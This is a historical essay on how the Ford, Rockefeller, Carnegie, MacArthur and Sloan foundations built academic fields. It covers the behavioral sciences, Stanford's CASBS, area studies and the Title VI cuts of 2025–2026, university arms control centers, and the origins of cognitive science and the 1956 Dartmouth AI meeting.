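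The grant did eventually support behavioral research that the departments didn't control, as Ford had wanted. But for eight years nobody at Berkeley had the job of using it. Weaver normally knew which scientist would do the work, and roughly what the work would be, before he took a grant to his trustees. If Ford had asked for a director's name and a two-page plan in 1950, it would have discovered the problem before it sent the check. But that condition would also have favored universities that already had behavioral scientists, and Ford was trying to create new ones.

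### Mathematics lessons and other projects

Few social scientists knew much mathematics, so Ford paid the Social Science Research Council to teach them in summer programs, which did not depend on reforming a whole university. In the summer of 1952 a small group sponsored by the council collected problems from the social science literature that mathematicians could use in textbooks and courses, according to a notice headed *other activities*. The first summer institute followed in 1953. It was open to anyone from undergraduates to tenured professors with at least one semester of college mathematics. The political scientists Robert Dahl, Charles Lindblom and John Wahlke won places, but only Wahlke went.

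In late 1954 a committee reviewing the workshops hoped that mathematics would become "an Esperanto for the Babel's Tower of social scientists." It recommended that later sessions focus on problems that several disciplines shared, such as group behavior, or on widely useful tools, such as models of random processes. One semester of mathematics was little preparation for this ambition. But the workshops taught people a skill they could use in their own departments without those departments having to reorganize first.

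Ford had less success when it tried to get disciplines to combine their work. Berelson commissioned prominent scholars, including Robert Merton, Paul Lazarsfeld and Herbert Simon, to write "systematic inventories" of what behavioral scientists had established. "None of them came off," he recalled, and he eventually wrote one for the whole field with a colleague. In his five-year report, he called the attempts to stimulate interdisciplinary research "particularly disappointing." The historian Roger Geiger, whom Pooley cites, observed that most of the disappointments in this report came from Ford's attempts to reform the behavioral sciences, while the successes largely strengthened what the disciplines were already doing.

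### The center at Stanford

Ford's largest grant under the program created the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which opened near Stanford University in 1954. The idea was partly Lazarsfeld's. Frank Stanton, a CBS executive and an old associate of his, recalled in an oral history (Columbia University Libraries, *Frank Stanton*, 2006) that in the 1930s Lazarsfeld already wanted social scientists to have something like the postdoctoral programs in science and medicine. Lazarsfeld interested Berelson, his former student at Columbia, in the idea, and Berelson took it to Ford.

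Lazarsfeld and Merton proposed an institute to train advanced graduate students and junior scholars. Simon, the sociologist Edward Shils and others opposed this design, and Ford dropped it. By Berelson's account, the whole plan for a center nearly failed for lack of support before Samuel Stouffer saved it at a meeting. Stouffer, who had led a celebrated wartime study of American soldiers, persuaded several senior Ford officials that social scientists needed a center of this kind.

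Lazarsfeld probably wanted to run the center himself, but Gaither decided he was the wrong person and asked Stanton to chair its board. Stanton was by then absorbed in television and, as he told Columbia University Libraries, had almost forgotten the plan. He and his colleagues persuaded Ralph Tyler, a dean at the University of Chicago and an expert on educational testing, to become the first director. Tyler held the post from 1953 to 1967, according to the University of Chicago Library.

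Ford spent $10.35 million (about $130 million today) to establish and endow the center. That was 43 percent of the program's budget by the lower total and 25 percent by the higher one. The center invited established scholars rather than students, usually for a year, and gave them no set duties. Stanton said that he and Tyler had looked for people who were difficult to extract from their jobs. The economist Milton Friedman was an early fellow. Only two women were fellows in the first four years, according to Social Science Space's *A Pioneering Behavioral Science Think Tank at the Crossroads* (2014).

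Berelson had wanted the center to lead new developments in the behavioral sciences, but in 1972 he complained that Tyler had turned it into "a kind of retreat," which was good for the fellows but not obviously for the field. He called the result "disappointing though very successful." Because Ford had endowed the center, that choice belonged to Tyler and the board. The center's name did little to limit them, and when an interviewer asked Stanton what "behavioral sciences" had meant in it, he said he would have to look at his notes.

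CASBS's *Facts at a Glance* lists 30 Nobel Prizes among the center's 2,575 fellows. This is even weaker evidence of cause than Beadle's count of Rockefeller laureates, because the center set out to invite people who were already in demand. Margaret Levi, who became its director in 2014, admitted to Social Science Space that it is very hard to prove that famous books by fellows such as John Rawls would not have happened without the center. She was certain about only one book, *Analytic Narratives*, which she had written there with other fellows. That seems reasonable, since a joint book depends on its authors being in the same place, whereas Rawls could have finished his elsewhere.

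The endowment kept the center independent for more than fifty years but never made it rich. Until about 2008, most of the endowment still came from Ford's original money. Levi explained that other donors saw little reason to pay privileged professors to take a year off from teaching to write, since they considered writing part of a professor's job. In 2008 the center became part of Stanford. Around the same time it began to accept applications for fellowships, and Levi later moved it toward shorter stays and group projects. Ford funded the center again in 2017, with $450,000 for one year and a provisional agreement for two more (CASBS 2017).

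### Why the trustees closed the program

Senior people at Ford opposed the program from the beginning. Paul Hoffman, the foundation's first president after the Gaither study, called the behavioral sciences a good field in which to "waste millions and get nothing." His associate director, Robert Hutchins, had helped promote Yale's Institute of Human Relations in the 1920s but had since turned against quantitative social science. He called the plans "utter nonsense" and asked the foundation to record that he had nothing to do with hiring Berelson. Both men had left by 1953, when Gaither became president, so they can't have been directly responsible for what happened in 1957.

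The trustees, who came from industry and the universities, remained hostile to the program. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, they saw it as soft and unscientific at best, and at worst as the riskiest thing Ford did. Berelson and his staff organized a conference on school desegregation but could not turn it into a program the trustees would accept. His proposals for research on Indigenous peoples and on race in the American South were also too controversial.

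Congress added to the pressure by investigating foundations twice in these years. In 1952 a House committee under Eugene Cox, a Georgia Democrat, looked for subversive influence in them and found little. B. Carroll Reece, a Tennessee Republican, thought this inquiry inadequate and led a second, which held hearings in 1954. Berelson was listed in the hearings among Ford's "dubious staff" because he had once served on a Chicago committee that welcomed Hewlett Johnson, an English clergyman known as the "Red dean of Canterbury." Ford had chosen the name "behavioral sciences" partly to avoid accusations of socialism, but critics made them anyway. Others on the right attacked the program's claim to objectivity as amoral "scientism."

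Gaither protected the program until he stepped down in 1956. Henry Heald succeeded him, and the trustees closed the program in 1957. Asked for the reason in 1972, Berelson said, "I really don't know and I don't know whether anybody does." He was sure that politics had something to do with it. He also reported a rumor among "well-placed people" that the trustees had made Heald's appointment conditional on closing the program.

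The rumor is secondhand, but it fits the dates better than the other explanations. The trustees had disliked the program for years, and the Reece hearings had taken place three years before they closed it. Gaither's departure was the recent change. Pooley similarly attributes the closure to pressure from Congress and arguments over a handful of grants, when Gaither was no longer there to reassure the trustees.

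Berelson thought the program had also created "some ill will for itself." He blamed its habit of initiating projects, its refusal to give departments money to spend freely, its appearance of having a "line," and even its name, which was unfamiliar and which people associated with a powerful foundation. Ford let him make a large number of terminal grants, more than in any other year, so most grantees had some time to find other support.

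### Political science and economics

In *The Ford Foundation and the rise of behavioralism in political science* (2012), Hauptmann makes the strongest case that the program changed an academic discipline. Behavioralists studied voters, parties and interest groups, often through surveys, instead of the history of constitutions and laws. In less than twenty years, behavioralism went from almost unknown to one of the main approaches in political science. Hauptmann argues that Ford shaped the approach, sped up its rise and helped establish it in universities.

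Ford's officers had little interest in political science, which they considered less scientific than psychology or sociology, and seldom made large grants to political scientists. Hauptmann argues that the program influenced political science mainly through university administrators, who noticed that social scientists could now bring in outside money and began to judge departments by it. Drawing on the historian Rebecca Lowen, she writes that Stanford's provost, Frederick Terman, wanted a prominent behavioralist to replace a political theorist who had died in 1957. The department persuaded him to hire one behavioralist, Heinz Eulau, and one traditional theorist, Mulford Sibley. Sibley didn't stay long, partly because he seemed unlikely to win grants. In 1963 and 1964 Stanford hired two more leading behavioralists, Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba.

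At Michigan, Marquis used one of his own Ford grants to save the job of Samuel Eldersveld, a young political scientist whose colleagues were about to fire him because he did empirical research. Eldersveld later chaired the department. The story comes from Marquis himself, who may have embellished it over the years, but it describes a specific decision that the money could have changed.

Ford probably deserves only part of the credit for the spread of behavioralism. Political scientists at Chicago were already studying political behavior in the 1920s. According to Feng (2023), in *Emily Hauptmann, Foundations and American Political Science*, the Carnegie Corporation, an older New York foundation, paid for the survey of the 1952 presidential election, and Rockefeller paid for those of 1956 and 1960. These surveys grew into the discipline's most important source of data on voters. Hauptmann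 argued in *Propagandists for the Behavioral Sciences* (2016) that Carnegie's support began earlier than Ford's and mattered at least as much. Without Ford, behavioralism would probably still have spread, but more slowly, and departments like Stanford's might have stayed more mixed.

Carnegie's methods also cast doubt on how much a field-builder needs a new name for the field. Its officers promoted the same kind of research but hid their part in it. They planned projects closely, then presented them as the work of the Social Science Research Council, whose leaders they had helped choose. Charles Dollard, who ran Carnegie after the war, later considered this work crucial and well timed, while Berelson regretted how hard Ford had pushed. Ford's open approach was more honest, though easier for outsiders to criticize.

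Economists were hardly affected by either campaign. Pooley and Solovey (2010), in *Marginal to the Revolution*, found that Ford at first tried to bring economics into the program because it thought economists would benefit from studying more closely how people actually behave. Most economists were uninterested or dismissive and thought the movement immature and faddish. They already had mathematics, prestige and a theory of their own. They could also refuse without losing Ford's money, because Ford funded economics through a separate program. A sociologist who disliked the behavioral sciences had no such alternative at Ford, so the economists' independence may owe as much to how the foundation divided its programs as to their confidence.

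### Did Ford impose a line?

Several critics thought the program rewarded one style of research. The Harvard sociologist Pitirim Sorokin attacked the name "behavioral sciences" as "sham-scientific slang." Hannah Arendt thought the field reduced human beings to conditioned animals. In early 1957 Berelson asked the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who had a Ford grant, to comment on a list of the "best men" in anthropology. She replied that the list was orthodox because it relied on people with conventional university jobs, and she suggested others from hospitals, other disciplines and the junior ranks.

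Berelson thanked her and told her that some of her candidates were already on his lists for other disciplines. The program closed before he could do much with the rest of her advice. He later defended his choices by saying that Ford had limited funds and was "out after knowledge and knowledgeable people."

A better defense is that Ford never had a doctrine precise enough to impose. It didn't define its central term, "behavioral sciences," and universities used very different criteria to decide which of their professors were behavioral scientists. Hauptmann points out that Ford didn't give universities a detailed blueprint either. The center, Ford's most expensive project, let its fellows write whatever they liked.

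Ford did not define the style of research it favored, but everybody understood that it preferred quantitative research to history, teams to lone scholars, and new institutes to old departments. At Stanford, this preference affected even professors who had never applied for a grant. Marquis later agreed with part of the criticism. In 1972 he said that he and Berelson had originally interpreted the behavioral sciences "much too narrowly," and that if he were starting again he would include policy and history.

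The term "behavioral sciences" outlasted Ford's program. In 1963 the National Academy of Sciences renamed its Division of Anthropology and Psychology the Division of Behavioral Sciences, and Berelson thought the term survived because scholars needed a collective word besides "social sciences." Its use leveled off in the 1970s and then declined. New patrons preferred to fund research within single disciplines, and reports of secret military and CIA involvement in social research made the movement look less neutral than its members had claimed. Today people mostly use "behavioral science" for psychology or behavioral economics, although economists had wanted nothing to do with Ford's program. When President Obama set up a behavioral science team in 2015, his order defined its subject as findings from those two fields.

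## Ford and university centers for area studies and arms control, 1946–1990s

While Bernard Berelson was trying to reform the social sciences, another part of the Ford Foundation was paying young scholars to study Asia, the Middle East and Africa. This area studies program cost several times as much as the behavioral sciences program and lasted much longer. The US government had already organized the first large area studies projects during the Second World War, and the Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation had then paid for two university centers on Russia.

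### The first Russian centers

In 1941 Geroid Robinson, a historian at Columbia University, took charge of Soviet research at the intelligence agency that became the Office of Strategic Services (OSS). The agency needed information about countries that few Americans had studied, so it recruited professors and their graduate students. The historian Norman Naimark, writing for the Association for Slavic, East European, and Eurasian Studies, argues that the field began in this wartime work rather than in the Cold War, as people often say. Universities were also teaching for the Army. A timeline by Indiana University Libraries shows that Indiana had courses in Russian and five other languages in 1942, and that Robinson drew up a research agenda for Russian area studies in 1943.

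Columbia's Russian Institute opened in the fall of 1946 in a row of brownstones on 117th Street, a later director recalled (quoted in Chen 2020). Now called the Harriman Institute, it describes itself as the first American academic center for the interdisciplinary study of Russia and the Soviet Union. Rockefeller supported it from the start. Robinson founded the institute and became its first director, having already run something similar in Washington. According to the Harriman Institute's *The War Years to the Post-Soviet World*, his successor was Philip Mosely, who had advised the State Department during the war.

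A scholar named Kozliakov, whose argument the Wilson Center summarizes, disputes that the intelligence service created the institute, despite the director's background. He found records showing that Columbia professors and Rockefeller officials had been discussing Russian research programs long before the institute was founded. If he is right, the foundation had its own plan, and the war supplied a working method and an experienced director.

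Carnegie took a more active part at Harvard, where the Russian Research Center opened in 1948. John Gardner, the Carnegie officer responsible, wanted psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists to study the Soviet Union. The first director, Clyde Kluckhohn, was an anthropologist best known for his work on the Navajo. He was not a Russia specialist, but he had studied Japanese morale for the government during the war. The center worked with the US Air Force on a large project to interview Soviet refugees.

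The government badly needed experts on the Soviet Union. In March 1946 it employed about two dozen, according to Humanities' *The Cold War's Organization Man* (2009). Two years later the new Central Intelligence Agency had 38 Soviet analysts, 12 of whom spoke any Russian. Columbia's institute trained nearly 170 students between 1946 and 1953, by Kozliakov's count, and they went into government, journalism and academia. That is only about 24 a year, but the total is more than four times the number of Soviet analysts the CIA had in 1948.

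The foundations' effect is easier to estimate in area studies than in molecular biology. The war had already produced the method, the first trained people and demand for their knowledge. But the federal government had no large program for graduate training on foreign regions until 1958, so Rockefeller and Carnegie probably gave Russian studies a head start of about ten years. The Rockefeller Foundation also ran a 12-year area studies program that gave grants to universities in eight countries, including Turkey, India and Japan.

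### Ford starts with people

Ford's interest in foreign regions also dates from the Gaither study, which had urged the trustees to work on international understanding. According to *The Ford Foundation and African Studies* (1976), fellowships for Asian and Near Eastern studies began in 1952, and some went to young scholars working in Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia. In 1954, Ford awarded more fellowships and made its first grants specifically for Africa south of the Sahara. The scheme came to be called the Foreign Area Fellowship Program, and Ford counts it among its earliest and largest fellowship commitments. Ford also notes that people trained under its international programs were active well into the 1990s.

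Starting with fellowships made sense because there were too few specialists. A specialist on Ethiopia has to learn a discipline and a difficult language and then spend a year or two in the country, and a history department has little reason to pay for that. If Ford had given ten universities money for African centers in 1952, they would mostly have competed for the same few professors. A fellowship also requires only that a university admit the student. The fellow finishes a doctorate in history or economics, and an ordinary department can then hire that person without reorganizing anything. And a fellowship always goes to someone who wants to spend it, whereas Berkeley left its behavioral sciences grant untouched for eight years.

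Ford spent $35 million on the fellowships over two and a half decades, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. As the number of specialists grew, Ford turned to funding institutions, starting with $15 million in 1960 (about $170 million today) for work on regions such as the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, East Asia and the Middle East. In 1961 it set aside another $21 million for programs at a larger group of universities, including Yale, Princeton, Michigan and Indiana.

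The two stages overlapped. In 1958 Ford gave Harvard $1 million, half of it for a new Center for International Studies, as The Harvard Crimson reported at the time. The center would spend $100,000 on running costs over five years and put the rest toward endowing two professorships, with Harvard paying the remainder. Harvard had already named Robert Bowie as director. Some of the other half went to reaching colleges without centers at little cost. It paid for five to eight college teachers a year to study East Asia at Harvard, so that they could start courses on it at their own colleges or add Asian material to existing ones.

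Ford seems to have let universities make many of the decisions. One set of its grants ranged from $60,000 to $900,000 and generally followed the universities' stated priorities, according to *The Ford Foundation and African Studies*. In a later analysis, only about $330,000 of that money could be clearly assigned to African studies, because much of the rest had gone to libraries, graduate fellowships and other purposes without being divided by region. That was probably good for the universities, since a library or fellowship fund can serve several regions, but it makes the effect on any one region hard to trace.

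Ford is usually said to have spent more than $270 million on the whole effort, roughly $3 billion today, and to have trained more than 1,500 graduate students. The sums that Philanthropy Roundtable lists total $71 million, so the larger figure must include much more than the fellowships and the grants of 1960 and 1961. It works out to $180,000 per student, far more than a fellowship cost in the 1950s, so most of the money evidently went to professors, libraries, research and general university programs. The number of students is therefore a fair measure of what the fellowships achieved but not of what Ford's spending as a whole did. The fellowships cost at most about $23,000 per student, assuming that all of the $35 million went to students and none to established scholars.

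The fellowships did not produce area specialists equally across disciplines. Richard Lambert's 1973 review of language and area studies found that political scientists were more dominant among social scientists working on Africa than on any other region except Southeast Asia. He counted 55 economists in the African group, about average for a world region. Economists had also stayed away from the behavioral sciences. In both cases, economics offered them a secure career without the extra training, and fellowships that paid for years of language study could not make economics departments value it.

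### The federal government as successor

Congress created a federal program for area studies in 1958, in Title VI of the National Defense Education Act. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the year before, and the law funded education in science, mathematics and foreign languages on national security grounds. Title VI supports university centers that study particular regions and fellowships for students learning less commonly taught languages. Congress later moved the program under the Higher Education Act of 1965.

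Ford's work was probably a minor reason for the law, and Ford did not have to recruit the government as its successor. But without the foundations, the new federal program would have had fewer centers to support and fewer people to run them. Ford and the government then both funded area studies for several years, and Ford made its largest grants to universities after Title VI had started.

Ford began to withdraw in the later 1960s, when a much bigger federal program seemed to be coming. In 1966 Congress passed the International Education Act, which authorized spending on graduate centers and undergraduate programs in international studies. Congress had to appropriate the money separately, and it never did. The Vietnam War was taking up money and attention, and enthusiasm for new international programs had faded.

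McGeorge Bundy became Ford's president the same year, after five years as national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Under him the foundation gave more attention to race and other domestic problems and wound down its large university grants for area studies. It seems to have acted as though the money were already on its way once the act passed. A slower exit, tied to actual appropriations, would have protected the centers better, although Ford could not have funded them forever. The fellowships outlasted the large institutional grants, so students were less affected. The historian David Engerman, in a book he discussed with Inside Higher Ed, argues that Soviet studies began to decline well before the Soviet Union fell.

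The handover did not fail completely, since Title VI went on for decades and universities kept many of the professors. Zsuzsánna Magdó, who helps run a center for Russian and East European studies at the University of Pittsburgh, explains how this worked in *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* (2026). Federal grants gave universities a reason to keep spending their own money, because to qualify, a university has to maintain language teaching, faculty in several disciplines and experienced staff, mostly at its own expense. The grants are modest. Thirteen centers for Russia, Eastern Europe and Eurasia recently shared a little over $3.3 million, or about $250,000 each.

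### Title VI in 2025 and 2026

The arrangement broke down in 2025. That spring the Department of Education closed the office that ran Title VI, where seven people had administered it directly, and gave the programs to four people who already had full workloads. In September it told all 228 grantees that it would not continue their grants, saying their work was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Congress had provided money for the year, but its stopgap law did not specify how the department should spend it, so the department moved the funds to other programs. At least 80 centers and programs asked the department to reconsider, and it sent them all the same refusal.

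According to Magdó, the cancellation eliminated over $30 million in fellowships for about 1,900 students planning to study more than a hundred languages. A congressional letter from Rep. Beyer's office cites over 1,500 fellowships and roughly 350 cancelled grants, so the totals depend on what one includes. Many centers supported students for the year with leftover money and help from their universities, but some graduate students had to enroll elsewhere.

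The jobs most at risk were those the grants paid for, such as running fellowships and organizing programs for schools and the public. Some of the people in these jobs received layoff notices for the spring of 2026. Universities also froze or ended some language teaching posts without tenure. Tenured professors were much safer. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill announced that it would close all six of its area studies centers, then said it was revising the decision after receiving over 400 pages of letters supporting them.

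In January 2026 both houses of Congress voted to fund Title VI again, this time requiring adequate staff and regular reports. The U.S. Department of Education did not hold the usual competition. It and the State Department offered $70 million for a new program, Centers Aligned with Areas of National Need, in awards of $1.2 million to $1.4 million over four years, according to NAICU's *ED and State Departments to Award $80 Million in International Education Grants*. That would fund 50 to 58 centers. The Department of Education listed Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Hungarian, Polish, Russian and Czech as examples of suitable languages. It allowed for others but did not mention Arabic or Chinese.

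On September 25, five days before the end of the fiscal year, the Trump administration proposed to cancel $69.6 million of the $70.3 million that Congress had provided for Title VI's domestic programs. The remaining $0.7 million was less than the smallest award planned for the new centers. The administration said the programs had abandoned their core mission for "woke and wasteful projects." Congress normally has 45 days to approve a proposed cut, and the administration must spend the money if it does not. In a "pocket rescission" like this one, the proposal arrives so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days are over (Hermes, 2026, *Trump rescinds funds from higher ed programs*). Senate appropriators called the move illegal (Roll Call, 2026, *White House cancels health, education funds approved by Congress*), and the Government Accountability Office has previously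 said the same of the practice.

The House Appropriations Committee had meanwhile approved a bill that would end the program in the following fiscal year (Bernstein, *House Appropriators Vote Out Education Spending Bill With Deep Cuts*). Congress never appropriated money for the International Education Act. It did appropriate money for Title VI in 2025 and 2026, but the administration declined to spend it as intended. A foundation that hopes the government will take over its program needs a law and then, every year, both an appropriation and an administration willing to spend it.

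### Did area studies serve intelligence?

Critics such as the historian Bruce Cumings have argued that area studies developed to serve American power, and that foundations and intelligence agencies together decided which regions and questions scholars studied. Much in the early history supports their argument. Robinson came from the OSS, the Air Force took part in Harvard's refugee interviews, and until the 1960s the government secretly funded security research at several universities, mostly Princeton and Yale, where the CIA also recruited. Some university leaders at the time were uncomfortable with such close ties to government. In 1951 Yale's president objected to the policy-oriented work of its Center of International Studies, and Rockefeller helped the center and many of its professors move to Princeton.

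Engerman accepts that government shaped the field but disputes that it controlled what scholars did. He argues in *The ironies of the Iron Curtain* that Cold War money expanded the study of Slavic literature, language and history, and that scholars in these subjects soon dominated many of the field's main organizations. Much of their best work emphasized what the Slavic world had in common with Western Europe and the United States, even though the field was supposed to study an enemy. The field also admitted people with surprisingly varied politics, including many with past or present ties to radical parties.

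In *Russia and the US in the Mirrors of Academic Research* (2022), Ivan Kurilla calls such work "enemy studies," but he observes that it included the humanities as well as the social sciences and was not always useful for political or military planning. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, Engerman said in 2010 that other American academics saw Soviet studies very differently from how people in the field saw it. In the subtitle of his article on Mosely, he credits the field with moderating American policy.

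Some specialists on other regions openly opposed the government's aims. In 1965 George Kahin, an expert on Southeast Asia at Cornell, spoke against the Vietnam War at a national teach-in in Washington. His younger colleague John Lewis, who studied China, also worked against the war. Both opposed it as experts on the region, so training meant to supply the government with expertise also helped its critics.

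The critics are most persuasive about why the money existed and which regions it favored. Nobody would have paid to train so many Russian speakers if the Soviet Union had been a friendly country of little military importance. The critics are also right about particular projects with a government client. But a student who spent three years learning Russian on a fellowship could then write about Tolstoy, and many evidently did similar work. Some scholars may have avoided a topic, or never got a job, because of their politics, but neither side can easily settle this because such people leave fewer traces in the archives than those who prospered.

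### Bundy's centers for arms control

In 1973 Ford returned to the universities to support work on arms control, a much narrower purpose. Arms control meant limiting nuclear weapons through agreement with the Soviet Union, and most of the Americans who understood it had learned the subject while advising the government in the 1940s and 1950s. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, was one of them. He had advised President Eisenhower on disarmament and attended the first Pugwash conference, a 1957 meeting of Soviet and Western scientists. He and Bundy worried that nobody would replace his generation.

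Steven Miller, who has spent much of his career at the Harvard center, wrote its history from documents and colleagues' recollections. According to local legend, Doty and Bundy worked out the idea for university centers over a pitcher of martinis in Aspen, Colorado, and sketched it on a napkin. Miller cannot confirm the napkin detail, but he is more confident that Ford made the grants on its own initiative, and that Bundy treated them as a personal priority and bypassed the foundation's usual procedures.

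Bundy convened a panel of consultants, and the trustees set aside $4.5 million in March 1973, about $34 million in today's money, based on its report. According to Ford's annual report that year, the money was meant to train scholars and scientists who could offer expert guidance on arms control, and to renew the field's ideas. The first grants went to Harvard, Cornell, MIT and an institute in Geneva. Stanford received a similar grant at about the same time. John Lewis, the China specialist, who had moved there from Cornell, founded its center.

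Harvard received $3 million, two-thirds of the original appropriation. Bundy had been dean of its Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and Doty didn't have to write the long proposal a stranger would have needed. This usefully sped up the grant, and Doty was an obvious choice. But a program that depends on one president's friendships will tend to find its talent where he used to work. Open Philanthropy later also started with a trusted leader when it funded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

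| | Harvard | Cornell |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Paul Doty, chemist | Franklin Long, chemist |
| Start | 1973, with Ford's grant | 1970, before Ford's grant |
| First Ford grant | $3 million | $400,000 over five years |
| Ford endowment | $4 million (1977) | $500,000 (1978), plus $250,000 from Cornell |
| Main later patron | Belfer family, from 1997 | MacArthur Foundation, for about 25 years |

Harvard used its money mainly to train people. The program supported 11 graduate and postdoctoral fellows in its first academic year. By the next year Doty had a directing staff of four and 21 research fellows, and more than 400 fellows passed through over the following quarter century. In 1976 the program started *International Security*, which became one of the leading journals on war and strategy. The journal gave young scholars somewhere to publish work that was too technical for general political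 science journals and too political for scientific ones.

In 1977 Ford endowed Harvard's program as the Center for Science and International Affairs, the first of six research centers planned for the Kennedy School of Government, according to The Harvard Crimson's *$4 Million Granted to Kennedy School*. Ira Jackson, an associate dean, told the Crimson that the program would no longer have to do "job shop" studies for the government or depend on annual grants (*A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*).

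Long's program at Cornell was the only one of the group with "peace" in its name, a word its founders chose deliberately. Its first project, which predated Ford's grant, was a study of the American air war in Indochina by physicists and political scientists who opposed the war. They worked entirely from public sources and covered environmental damage as well as civilian casualties. The study was published as a book in 1972, and American military academies were still assigning it in the twenty-first century. Ford's grant paid for research and a weekly seminar, but Cornell had found its leader and subject without Ford's help.

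### How much the centers influenced policy

Two later secretaries of defense came from these centers, William Perry from Stanford and Ashton Carter from Harvard. Perry had been a senior Pentagon official before he joined Stanford's center, so his case mainly shows that the center could attract important people. Carter is better evidence that the centers gave young physicists a career that physics departments did not offer. He moved from physics into defense policy in the early 1980s and later directed the Harvard center.

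Ford also paid for the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a series of regular meetings between American and Soviet scientists that improved understanding between the two sides and contributed to some arms control proposals. When Bundy worked for Kennedy, he opposed informal contacts of this kind that the physicist Leo Szilard suggested, but he supported them once better-connected scientists proposed them. Personal connections to the funder affected what kind of work got done, as well as who did it.

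How one judges the results also depends on what one thinks arms control was for. The treaties of the 1970s limited some weapons while the United States and the Soviet Union kept building tens of thousands of warheads. People who wanted disarmament saw this as managing the arms race, while opponents on the right thought the United States should stop negotiating and win it. Ford's centers fell somewhere between these positions, which made them useful to officials in both parties but meant they left out some of the harder questions about whether to have the weapons at all.

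Cornell's physicists were less cautious. With colleagues at the University of Illinois, they organized a boycott of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. By 1987 more than half of the physicists in the country's top 20 departments had pledged not to work on it. Several of the organizers also did research on missile defense, funded by the MacArthur Foundation rather than the Pentagon.

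### After Ford left

The Chicago-based MacArthur Foundation became the main patron of the field in 1984. Ruth Adams, former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, ran its program and helped distribute $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years. Even adjusted for inflation, her program spent more in an average year than the total Ford had set aside in 1973. She also supported anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars who had never thought of themselves as experts on security.

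After the Cold War ended, most of the large foundations lost interest. Ford turned further toward social justice and education in the United States. An overview for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund focused on the largest foundations because they supplied most of the field's grant money. This concentration meant that a decision by two or three boards could leave dozens of programs short of money. MacArthur continued its grants for research and writing on security until 2005 but widened the subject to include migration, refugees and sustainability.

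Ford had foreseen the problem at Cornell and tried to prevent it with a contract. When it offered the university $500,000 in 1978, it required Cornell to add $250,000, making an endowment of $750,000, and to contribute another $30,000 a year, rising to keep up with costs. At 4 percent, the endowment would yield about $30,000 a year, so the annual contribution would have roughly doubled the program's secure income. Cornell's president accepted and offered to look for more endowment money.

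Cornell never made the annual payments. In 1983 one of its vice presidents wrote in a memo that the university might also be "delinquent" on its commitment to seek more endowment. Later attempts to get administrators to honor the agreement failed. By then Bundy had left Ford, the foundation's interests had changed, and nobody there was checking. Ford could in theory have demanded its endowment back, but that would have hurt the program it was trying to protect.

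The same kind of grant worked much better at Harvard. The center had $4 million, a place in a growing professional school, and hundreds of former fellows, some of them powerful. In 1997 the Belfer family endowed it again, and it took their name. Ford's endowment helped the center survive, but Harvard's ability to find another donor probably helped more. In Europe, governments supported peace research institutes in cities such as Oslo, Stockholm and Frankfurt, which continued after the Cold War without depending on private donors. Judging by Title VI, an American program with government money might not have been as safe.

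In 2002 MacArthur tried another way to make its influence last. It offered to initially fund university posts for scientists to teach and study security policy, if the universities agreed to keep the posts going afterwards. Cornell created a new post, as the foundation intended, but many other universities used the money for existing ones. A tenured professor is harder to drop than a seminar series, though funders have difficulty telling whether a university has created a new post or renamed an existing one.

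A dominant patron can narrow a field while supporting it. In 2015 two researchers who had been studying how to eliminate nuclear weapons asked MacArthur for money to continue their project, and its staff told them to change the subject to stability with small numbers of weapons. The same year the foundation replaced many of its smaller grants with a $100 million "big bet" on reducing nuclear danger. Its own evaluation in 2021 found that the number of nuclear weapons worldwide had changed little, and that the system for controlling them was considerably weaker than when the program began.

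## Sloan and cognitive science, 1955 to the 2000s

The Sloan Foundation took up cognitive science in 1976, about twenty years after the research began. In the early 1950s most experimental psychologists in the United States were behaviorists, who thought psychology could be scientific only if it studied only observable behavior. Over the next few years some psychologists, linguists and computer programmers began to treat remembering, reasoning and speaking as ways of processing information. Other foundations paid for several of their early meetings, with grants far smaller than Ford's for the behavioral sciences.

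### A "modest gamble" at Dartmouth

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a two-month research meeting the following summer. He applied with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. Their proposal contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence." In its opening, reprinted in Dr. Dobb's, they conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Ten men would spend the summer trying to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. McCarthy hoped to have a model of such a machine almost ready to program before they arrived, according to Hertog in Dartmouth's alumni magazine.

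Warren Weaver was by then Rockefeller's vice president for the natural and medical sciences, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1955* (1955). He had also written a book on the theory of communication with Shannon. This background made him unusually qualified to judge the proposal, but the Rockefeller Archive Center describes his support as restrained. He left the decision to Robert Morison, the director for biological and medical research, who offered $7,500 for five weeks, a little over $90,000 in today's money. Morison told McCarthy that his colleagues found mathematical models of thought "difficult to grasp very clearly" and were willing to make only "a modest gamble." IBM, Bell Laboratories and RAND helped their own researchers attend.

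Philanthropy Roundtable gives Rockefeller's $7,500 grant too much credit when it writes that the grant "initiated a vast and valuable new area of knowledge." Researchers were evidently finding each other without Rockefeller's help. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were not among the applicants, wrote the first working AI program, which proved theorems in logic. They presented it in September 1956 at an MIT symposium on information theory, where the linguist Noam Chomsky spoke about grammar and the psychologist George Miller about the limits of short-term memory. In *The cognitive revolution*, Miller (2003) dates the conception of cognitive science to the second day of that symposium.

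There is a stronger case that Rockefeller's grant for the Dartmouth meeting spread the name "artificial intelligence." Researchers at Carnegie Mellon called closely related work "information-processing psychology," and without the meeting, that label or another might have become standard. Rockefeller made no larger grant in computing afterwards, because companies and the military were paying for more and more of the research.

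### A summer school and a center

In the summer of 1958, two years after Dartmouth, the Social Science Research Council brought 20 social scientists to RAND in California for three weeks to introduce them to the new methods. Newell and Simon directed the course, and the staff of seven included Miller and Minsky. The participants studied programs that simulated complicated mental tasks and learned some programming, at a time when each program had to be written for a particular machine. Ford, RAND and the council supported the work.

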